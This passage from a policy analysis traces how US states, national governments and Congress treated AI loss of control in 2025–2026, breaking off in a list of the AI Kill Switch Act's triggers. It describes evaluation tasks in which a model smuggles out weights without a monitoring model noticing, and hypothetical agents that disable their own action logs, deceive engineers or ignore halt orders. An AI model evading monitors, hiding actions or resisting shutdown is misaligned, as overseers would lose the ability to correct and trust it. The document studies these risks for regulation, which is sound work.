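The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The second trigger matters for control because the cause of an accident may take time to establish. If the hospital's engineers see that the agent ignored a halt order and hurt a patient, the 72 hours start once they tell the developer, even if a full analysis of the agent's logs would take ten days.

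The new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Large developers pay for the office and must file a statement every two years listing their owners and contacts, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsors' account, presents the office as one of the main additions to California's model.

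The office can also write rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would improve safety and transparency. It could use this power to require reports of escaped weights even when nobody was hurt, which would restore part of what the rewrite removed. Developers might argue that the legislature chose to require reports only of critical safety incidents, and that an office cannot widen that duty by regulation. The office has the better argument, since the law expressly allows for reporting beyond what the act already requires.

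New York's law neither protects whistleblowers nor requires independent audits. The bill included both provisions when its sponsors introduced it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, but legislators later dropped them.

### Illinois adds auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such an AI safety law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to Capitol News Illinois, he argued that Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but were unwilling to.

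The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match New York's on every point that concerns control. They include the same three routes to catastrophic risk, the same harm threshold and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Illinois also adopted New York's 72-hour deadline, maximum penalties and registration scheme. Like California's law, the act protects whistleblowers and uses the verb "approaches" in stating what a framework must describe.

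It adds a requirement for an annual audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer if that is later, the company must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

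Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether a new model can switch off its monitoring before the model is widely used inside the company. The auditor can ask for the test records and find out whether the company ran the tests and, if the model failed, whether it delayed internal use. California's officials would receive only a summary from the company. The auditor might also notice an episode of deception that the company decided not to report.

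However, the auditor has to assess only compliance, not whether the model is controllable, so a company that promises little can pass easily. The act requires a framework to cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", but it sets no minimum for the tests. The auditor gets access to "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, and a developer could argue that this means documents and not the model itself. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so the auditor would examine it only indirectly, through the framework's commitments on identifying and responding to incidents.

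Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Oddly, though, the duty to publish and follow a framework starts on the same day in 2028 as the duty to hire an auditor. Auditors can therefore find breaches of Illinois's framework rules only from 2028, although large companies will already have frameworks to comply with the other two laws.

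### One standard or a fixed definition

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework", while Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are accurate because the laws' definitions agree but their procedures differ.

Developers benefit more from shared definitions than they would from shared deadlines. Lawyers and engineers need days to decide whether an agent that ignored a halt order has evaded control, and whether that could contribute to 50 casualties, but they can now do this once for three states. Different deadlines are easier to manage, since a company that always reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. Illinois has barred its cities from regulating frontier models, which gives companies some protection from local rules.

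New York and Illinois, like California, left "evading" and "loss of control" undefined, so the three states' attorneys general could interpret the same words differently. A court ruling in one state would not bind the others, but a California ruling would at least be persuasive in New York because the two laws use the same terms.

The argument against convergence is that it has also copied SB 53's gaps, such as having no duty to report most escapes that hurt nobody. If California strengthened SB 53, as OpenAI has asked it to, New York and Illinois would keep the older rules until their own legislatures acted. Opponents could also object that any change would break up a common standard. Leading the Future used the argument that state laws create a patchwork against Bores before a second state had enacted such a law.

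Supporters of the state laws expected them to grow. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said in IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the California and New York laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line". Bores said the RAISE Act had proved that SB 53 was not a ceiling. So far the laws' procedures have grown as supporters expected, but neither New York nor Illinois changed the wording of the three routes to catastrophic risk. For now, that makes the concern that the definition will stay fixed the stronger argument. If the reporting duty widens without a new vote, it will most likely be through New York's rule-making office.

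## Retreat and rewording in executive policy, 2025 to 2026

While three American states were writing the risk of a model escaping human control into law, several national governments stopped mentioning it. The heading "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security", from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*, fits American policy in 2025 better than British policy. Comparing what governments published before and after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 shows where the wording on control disappeared and where it only moved.

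### The summits after Seoul

The third international AI summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Nine months earlier, ministers in Seoul had recognised that a model might be able or inclined to evade human oversight. The Paris statement (AI Action Summit, 2025) does not mention evasion, deception or replication. Its signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", as well as open, inclusive and ethical, and they focused mostly on digital divides, jobs and AI's energy use. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", such as disinformation.

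Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit had looked forward to proposals on risk thresholds and to the final version of Bengio's scientific review. The Paris statement mentions neither. The scientific body it supports is a planned United Nations panel.

According to Business Standard (2025), 58 countries signed, along with the European Union and the African Union, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. China signed, although it had not signed in Seoul. Of the 27 countries whose ministers had backed the Seoul paragraph, 20 signed, all except Israel, Kenya, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The governments that signed both texts may not have changed their minds, since the later one commended the Seoul summit and the host of a summit largely sets its agenda. It is hard to blame the omission on the Trump administration alone, because the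 United States did not sign the text.

The declaration from the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, won far more support, with 88 countries adopting it (*88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration*). *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom among the adopters. The preamble, reproduced in NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), begins with the principle that humanity should share the benefits of AI. The declaration's seven pillars include economic growth, science, wider access to AI resources and "secure and trusted systems".

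The hosts of the Paris summit had already made development its main subject, although The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts Paris among the earlier summits that emphasised frontier risks and credits India with widening the agenda to development. New Delhi differed in giving security its own pillar. That heading is broad enough to cover both data theft and a model that does not follow its operators' instructions, so governments that disagree about the second can still endorse it. Similarly, China signed the vaguer text at Bletchley but not the more precise one at Seoul.

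### Britain renames its institute

The British government created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) named four subjects for the institute's first tests. One was loss of control, described as a risk that human overseers could no longer effectively constrain a system's behaviour. Testers were to look for "abilities and tendencies" such as deceiving operators, replicating, and adapting to people's attempts to intervene. The launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, called humanity's complete loss of control over AI the "most unlikely but extreme risk".

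Three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's work, all of which involve a human wrongdoer. Kyle added a team on criminal misuse. He said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but also that its work "won't change". Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, saw the change as a pivot from "safety" to "national security", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.

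Ten days later Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons science committee, to explain the new name. Kyle (2025) cited Bengio's review and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He made the same point that day in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), and added that the government must not ignore such risks. The press release had not mentioned risks from the models themselves, so anyone who read only that would reasonably have concluded that the government had dropped the subject.

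The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which techUK (2025) dates to 6 May 2025, sets out six areas of risk, including "Autonomous Systems". This area covers misuse of AI "escalating out of control" and systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight. The wording is looser than that of 2023, because it includes harm by unsupervised systems that people could have stopped. The planned work is closer to the original remit. Researchers planned to study whether models can subvert the measures that control them, and whether they tend to try to escape human control permanently.

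The institute had also built 50 test tasks on self-replication. In one, a model must smuggle out a set of weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing. The tasks continued work the institute had promised in 2023.

In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, used the phrase "loss of control" in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He said that tracking abilities that could help AI evade human control was a research priority, and pointed to a fund of up to £15 million for alignment research. In Britain, the wording about control had thus moved from the institute's headline remit to its research programme. Bias and discrimination, which the 2023 remit had included under "societal impacts", were dropped. Neither remit gave the institute power over companies, and in 2023 the government had said it would not be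 responsible for any decision to release a model.

### The American institute and "demonstrable risks"

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a new name and focus for the US AI Safety Institute. It would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

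Biden's national security memorandum had given the institute those same three subjects and a fourth, system autonomy, which covered control. Lutnick's list omits only the fourth. The words "such as" let CAISI test for it anyway, but officials could cite "demonstrable" as a reason not to, since researchers had so far seen models evade oversight mainly in staged tests.

The US Department of Commerce asked CAISI to look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and "covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of foreign adversaries. CAISI therefore has a clearer mandate to check whether a Chinese model hides its actions than to check whether an American model does.

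Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Paulo Carvao saw the new name as "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and towards speed and competition (Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*). MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a note for the advocacy group ARI, saw the institute's "core mission" continuing. MacKenzie is right that its functions continued, because CAISI stayed within the same agency and kept testing models under voluntary agreements. But the subjects of its work did change, as Carvao's account suggests, with security replacing loss of control.

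### Control in the AI Action Plan

Seven weeks later the White House published its AI strategy, listed in the AGORA database as the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It contains the best American evidence that governments had not dropped the subject. One section is about breakthroughs in "interpretability, control, and robustness". Interpretability is the study of why a model produces a particular output, and robustness is how well the model withstands attempts to make it fail.

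The plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which makes any particular system hard to predict. It recommends a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also recommends that several agencies organise an event where academics test AI systems for weaknesses, including in "use control".

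The stated reason for this research is military. Unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. This concern covers part of loss of control, because people who cannot predict a model cannot reliably direct it. The section does not describe a model that resists direction, and it places no requirements on the companies that build models. A researcher who wanted to prevent a model from escaping could still do useful work under the DARPA programme, since the same methods apply to unpredictability and escape.

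### Pressure on the states

The plan also put pressure on state AI laws. It told the White House budget office to work with agencies that fund AI projects so that they would consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where a state's rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state AI rules obstructed its own work. But the plan said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation.

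In December 2025 Trump went further and ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law; only the state, a court or Congress can remove one. The administration objected to the burden and variety of state rules in general and did not single out their provisions on control. But the laws it threatened included SB 53, then the only American statute that listed evasion of control as a route to catastrophe. New York still signed its own version that month, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

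### China's framework

Chinese policy, by contrast, gave loss of control more prominence. A national standards committee on cybersecurity published the first version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024. The future risks it listed included AI acquiring outside resources on its own, replicating itself and seeking to take control from humans. The second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles.

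The framework is guidance and carries no penalties, so it resembles the G7 code more than the EU's Code of Practice. It supports the view that China's absence from the Seoul text was not a rejection of the idea, since China's own committee named self-replication four months later. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a Chinese official could not have signalled a policy change by replacing one word with the other, as Kyle and Lutnick did.

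### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier models. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the National Security Agency and other agencies develop classified tests of a model's ability to attack and defend computer systems, and use the results to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The order gave the agencies until 1 August to define that term. Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

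Unlike the Biden order that Trump revoked, the 2026 order assesses models only on cyber ability, and participation is voluntary. Its tests would identify a model that excels at finding software flaws, but not one that is a mediocre hacker and an expert at deceiving its overseers. Biden's definition could have covered both models.

The tests may still catch some models that could escape, because a model has to exploit a flaw in a closed test environment to break out of it. They do not show whether a model would try to escape. The review also comes just before a developer shares its model, when staff may already have used it inside the company for months.

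An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but Trump rejected it over fears for innovation, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. The center also doubted that the government could carry out the tests, because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the bodies involved, had lost a third of its staff.

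Yet the administration was willing to use compulsion. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which had once proposed Biden's reporting rule, used its power over exports to direct Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its newest models. The apparent reason was a warning from another company that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Officials were therefore acting against a danger from human attackers, but they could have used the same powers to address other risks.

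### "Steerable, and controllable"

Language about control returned to American policy that week, in a memorandum on the government's own AI purchases. The Congressional Research Service dates the document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, to 5 June. It requires the military and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This is the clearest demand for controllable AI in a presidential text since the revocation, but the duty falls on the agencies that buy the systems and does not extend to developers that do not sell to them.

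It is less clear whose control the memorandum refers to. In a September analysis for the Arms Control Association, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) attributes the administration's new caution partly to evidence that advanced models had circumvented guardrails set by their programmers. Klare also points to a dispute with Anthropic, which had insisted that the Defense Department not use its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk". The memorandum lets the government end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy.

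When a model refuses a military order because its developer trained it to, it is under the developer's control but not the user's. SB 53 mentions control by the developer "or" the user. Given the Anthropic dispute, the demand for "controllable" systems may be as much about suppliers' restrictions as about models that act on their own.

### The dismissal, the dialogue and the accord

In late summer 2026, Trump publicly dismissed the fear of an AI takeover. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes a post in which he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and called the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" a hoax. In a September post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

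His administration nevertheless made two agreements that month about the most powerful AI. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing's statement called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The channel could help if a model escaped in one country and spread to computers in the other, provided both governments counted that as an incident.

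Four days later Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. In corporate accounting, "internal controls" are the checks a company places on its own conduct, so the phrase does not by itself refer to control over a model. Unlike the accord, the July 2023 commitments named self-replication, but they did not provide for an auditor.

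### Why the wording changed

The Trump administration cited competition with China as its reason. The Action Plan describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and the Commerce Department wanted CAISI to help secure American dominance of international standards. Rivalry explains the hostility to reporting duties and long reviews, which slow companies down. It is a less convincing reason to stop naming loss of control, since research on why models ignore their operators does not delay products, and the Action Plan recommended that research. China is in the same race, yet it gave the danger more prominence in 2025.

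Distrust of the word "safety" explains more of the change in language. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security, and the Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. In Britain, Kyle said that the new name matched what the public expected of the institute, and that the institute would not decide what counts as bias. Officials in both countries objected to the work on speech and fairness that "safety" had come to include. This explains the British case well, because control research continued after the change of name, but it doesn't explain why the Commerce Department left out system autonomy, which has nothing to do with censorship.

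Doubt about the evidence could explain that omission. The doubt predated the Trump administration, since NTIA had called the risk speculative in July 2024, and the word "demonstrable" is consistent with it. The administration's actions in 2026 also support this explanation, because it wrote an order about cyber ability after Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model was highly skilled at finding software flaws. But officials who follow the evidence should also respond to evidence about control, and the June order left control out even though, according to Klare, rogue behaviour by models was one of the reasons for the order. Kyle had drawn a different conclusion from the same uncertainty, arguing that because nobody knew the full extent of the risks, the government should not ignore them.

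The remaining explanation, which Carvao and the Ada Lovelace Institute favoured, is a real change in priorities. It fits the summits, where hosts with other interests replaced frontier risk with development and most of the governments that had endorsed the Seoul wording accepted its absence. It fits Britain poorly, since the government kept paying for the research. In the United States the change was real but selective. The administration ended compulsory reporting, attacked state rules and stopped naming autonomy as a subject for tests, but it was prepared to restrict a company's models over fears of hackers and to demand controllable systems for its own use.

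## Federal bills in Congress, 2023 to 2025

Congress had never written Biden's reporting requirements into law, so Trump could end them in a day. Senators from both parties made proposals for doing so in 2023 and 2024, which covered weapons, cyberattacks and harm to consumers but not loss of control. A bill introduced in September 2025 defined loss of control broadly enough to cover a chatbot that strays from its assigned topic.

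### Licences, and "safety brakes"

In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. That September the two senators published a short framework for a law along those lines. Under the text released by Blumenthal's office, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Companies would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting adverse incidents, and the body could audit them.

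The senators were worried about breaches of privacy and civil rights, deepfakes, election interference, and the transfer of advanced models to China and Russia. They did not mention models that evade control or explain the omission. Their examples of "safety brakes" were notice that AI is making a decision about someone and a right to human review, not a way to stop a runaway model. Article 22 of the GDPR already gave Europeans this kind of oversight of individual decisions. The senators did not specify what the tests should cover, so the licensing body could have asked developers to test for self-replication, but it would not have been required to.

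### The four extreme risks of 2024

Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, published a much narrower plan with Senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King in April 2024. It covered only four "extreme risks", which were biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The absence of loss of control is more conspicuous because the plan was limited to extreme risks. According to AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), a developer would notify a federal overseer before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, build in safeguards, and obtain a licence before release. The overseer could license a low-risk model for open publication and limit a riskier one to vetted customers. Its review "would only consider" safeguards against the four risks.

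The senators explained their focus on weapons in a letter to colleagues, reproduced in the Office of Senator King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024). They feared that terrorists or hostile states would misuse advanced models, and cited warnings from the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the FBI. They described their plan as "in addition to, not at the exclusion of" proposals on other risks, and mentioned disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy and the future of work. Loss of control was not among these risks either, and they did not explain why they left it out.

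They also borrowed the compute threshold from Biden's executive order. They described the order's concern with catastrophic risk as a focus on weapons and cyberattacks, and did not mention its clause on AI evading human control.

A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human existence, asked the senators to fill the gap. MIRI's *Romney Framework comments* (2024) called for mandatory tests of "model autonomy", meaning harmful behaviour that comes from the model itself even when its user means well. MIRI wanted these tests both during training and before release. It also wanted security standards to stop a model from sending its own weights elsewhere.

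MIRI conceded that autonomy is harder to test for than misuse. To test for misuse, experts choose a dangerous task and see whether a person can complete it with the model's help, but to test for autonomy they have to find out everything the model can do. The sponsors did not cite this difficulty in their letter as a reason for leaving autonomy out. They more likely left it out because they relied on defence, intelligence and police officials, who mostly deal with hostile people.

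The plan had little chance of becoming law that year. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) quoted Romney as blaming a Congress that moves "as slow as molasses". He also said he wanted restrictions on actions that could have "existential" consequences. IBM was lobbying against any licensing regime. It wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for the harm they caused, a remedy that is less useful if the harm is irreversible.

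### A bill that ruled out other tests

On 19 December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned the framework into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. They added radiological threats to the framework's four risks and replaced the licence with a review by a new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Developers would run a test designed by the office on their models and send in the results. The office could then take up to 90 days to review a model and could prohibit its release if the safeguards against the five risks were inadequate. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could face up to ten years in prison.

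The office would have had more power over releases than any agency has under the later laws in California, New York and Illinois. But it could not have used that power against loss of control, because the bill barred it from requiring tests for "risks other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber risks". Reviewers would also have measured danger by how much a model added to a baseline, defined as the ability of "a person" to create one of these threats without the model. That method works for a chatbot that might help a terrorist, but not for a model that hides its actions from its developer, because it does not increase any person's abilities.

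The office's cyber evaluation might still have identified some models able to escape, and the tests under Trump's 2026 order may do the same. For models that deceive their overseers, the bill provided only for studies of "unforeseen challenges and new risks", the first due within three years.

In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) presented the bill from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran, King and Hassan as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment", but its text covers only misuse. The sponsors' announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Hassan's office, was about misuse by adversaries, terrorists and criminals, and promised companies a "presumption of approval". The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025,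 the day Romney left the Senate.

### Seven ways to lose control

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a new bill on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their public statements were about national security, jobs and civil liberties. A memo quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) gave loss of control as the first example of the incidents the government would collect data on.

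The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of seven things. Two imagined cases show how broad this definition is. In the first, a city library tells its chatbot to discuss only opening hours and events, but the chatbot helps a visitor write a birthday poem. In the second, a company asks an AI agent to speed up a slow database, and the agent switches off the log of its own actions without permission because the log takes up capacity.

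| An AI system... | Library chatbot | Database agent |
|---|---|---|
| "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming" | Yes | Only if someone had told it to keep the log running |
| "deviates from rules" that people set | Yes | Only if there was a rule about the log |
| "alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization" | No | Yes |
| "operates beyond the scope intended" | Yes | Yes |
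| "pursues goals that are different from those intended" | Arguably | Probably not, since it is still trying to speed up the database |
| "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" | No | Yes |
| "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity" | No | No |

The drafters joined the seven parts with "or", so the poem and the disabled log are both loss-of-control scenarios. Only the last part mentions harm. A lawyer could argue that its word "otherwise" implies that the first six parts also cover only behaviour harmful to humanity, which would exclude the poem. But that reading makes most of the list redundant, and the drafters could easily have put the condition at the top to apply it to every part.

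The definition's recurring phrase "designers or operators" creates the same kind of conflict as SB 53's "developer or user". If a developer forbids its model to write malware and a customer who counts as an operator asks for some, the definition, read literally, covers both refusal, which is contrary to the operator's instruction, and compliance, which deviates from the designer's rules.

The bill also defines "scheming behavior", which separates the two cases more clearly. The term covers behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators", for example by hiding true capabilities and objectives or by trying to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. The chatbot was not scheming, because it deceived nobody. The agent was scheming if it told its engineers that the log was still running. If it openly reported that it had switched the log off, it is unclear whether the definition applies,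 because the agent subverted oversight without deceiving anyone.

Even so, the distinction between loss-of-control scenarios and scheming has no consequences. The bill lists both as "adverse AI incidents", along with weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and attempts at any of these. It does not rank them, so the poem and an agent that lies about its monitoring have the same legal status.

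This broad definition mainly determines what the government studies, and researchers may want to record small acts of disobedience in case they predict larger ones. But testers would find some loss-of-control scenario in practically every chatbot, so an overall likelihood of "adverse AI incidents" would be of little use to Congress unless officials reported each kind separately. The definition could do more damage if Congress later copied it into a permanent law with penalties, and it would be unworkable if that law punished developers for every incident.

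### The programme at the Energy Department

The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Romney's group had listed the department as a possible overseer because it runs the national laboratories and is used to handling classified information. The program would offer classified tests of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, including attacks by expert red teams, and would bring in independent assessors where feasible. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks the testers found.

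Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over "materials and information necessary to carry out the program", which could include the system's code, training data and weights. With the weights, testers could run a model without its usual safeguards and see whether it disabled its monitoring. Collecting the weights of several leading models in one department would also make the department a target for thieves, and the bill sets no security standard for storing them.

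Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and then update it every year. The plan would cover test results on self-replication, scheming and automated AI development, and recommend standards and licensing requirements. The programme would also prepare options, which could include nationalization, in case "artificial superintelligence" seemed likely to arise. The bill uses this term for AI that works autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and might modify itself in ways that could circumvent human control. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

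### No pass mark

Nobody could release an advanced system without complying with the duties to take part and provide information. The bill has no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it did. If the department found that a model disabled its monitoring in half of all tests, the developer could still start selling the model the same day it received the report. By contrast, the office in the 2024 bill could block a release but could not require a test for this behaviour.

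The bill leaves it unclear when a developer has done enough to count as taking part. It sets no time limit for the tests, so a company that had given the department everything it asked for could argue that it could release its system while testing continued. The ban also applies only to giving outsiders access to a system, so a company could use its model internally. However, the duty to take part begins when a developer takes steps towards a training run, so officials might be able to examine the model at that stage.

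The penalty is a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation, with no maximum. A developer that refused to take part for a year would owe at least $365 million. By contrast, a court can impose at most $1 million per violation under SB 53.

### Reactions, and the bill at the end of 2025

Groups that worry about extreme risks welcomed the bill. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "serious attempt" at transparency and accountability (*Sen Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). A researcher at MIRI, writing in a personal capacity, found only "a handful of small issues" (MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025)). The bill met MIRI's main request from the year before, that models be tested for dangers that come from the models themselves.

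MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to adjust the compute threshold quickly, because it estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with about 1.25 × 10^25, well below the threshold. Under the bill, however, the energy secretary could only propose a new definition, which would take effect if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

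Sceptics of regulation had reason to be wary of the bill even though it set no pass mark. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), by a blogger who follows security legislation, called it "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to turn into active regulation, and noted that it came with no new funding. The prediction is plausible, because the Energy Department would have to recommend licensing requirements within a year, a form of regulation IBM had opposed in 2024. The lack of money might matter more to the tests themselves. Romney's bill had authorised $50 million for its office, while the department would have to pay for red teams and computers from its existing budget.

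The bill promised less protection for civil liberties than its sponsors' statements suggested. Its list of adverse incidents includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which, read literally, requires all three to suffer at once. The bill would also give no remedy to people whom an AI system had treated unfairly. In Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025), the civil-rights advocate Cody Venzke similarly complained that a separate plan by Senator Mark Kelly neglected discrimination in banking, education, employment and housing. He preferred an earlier bill by Senator Edward Markey that would have banned discriminatory algorithms.

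The Senate referred the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. In November 2025, the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, listed no later action and no co-sponsor except Blumenthal. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed the September referral as the latest step. Supporters began to push for a vote in 2026.

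## Federal bills in Congress in 2026

The bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would require developers to submit their models for testing, but it would not let any official stop a model that failed. Several 2026 proposals would give someone that power. They differ on who decides and how much danger must exist first, and most would also override state rules on frontier models.

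| | Trigger that concerns control | Who decides | What they may order | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House, July) | A model resists shutdown, hides something from its monitors, or pursues a goal nobody intended | Secretary of homeland security | Any proportionate step, up to shutdown | Stays in force |
| FRONTIER Act (House, July) | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, with evading control as one route | Secretary of commerce | Limits on development, release and internal use | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
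| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | Catastrophic risk, with no published definition | The government, subject to challenge in court | A block on release | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | The same harm as in the FRONTIER Act, with evading the developer's controls as one route | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Suspension of a model | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

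### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July, the week after Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The break-in drew attention to the bill but probably did not prompt it, because the published text is dated 13 July.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would need the technical ability to stop such a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that no existing law guarantees this ability, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). His claim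 is true of SB 53, which does not mention shutdown.

The Department of Homeland Security could intervene after a "covered incident", which could be any of the following:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
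- a "loss-of-control scenario".

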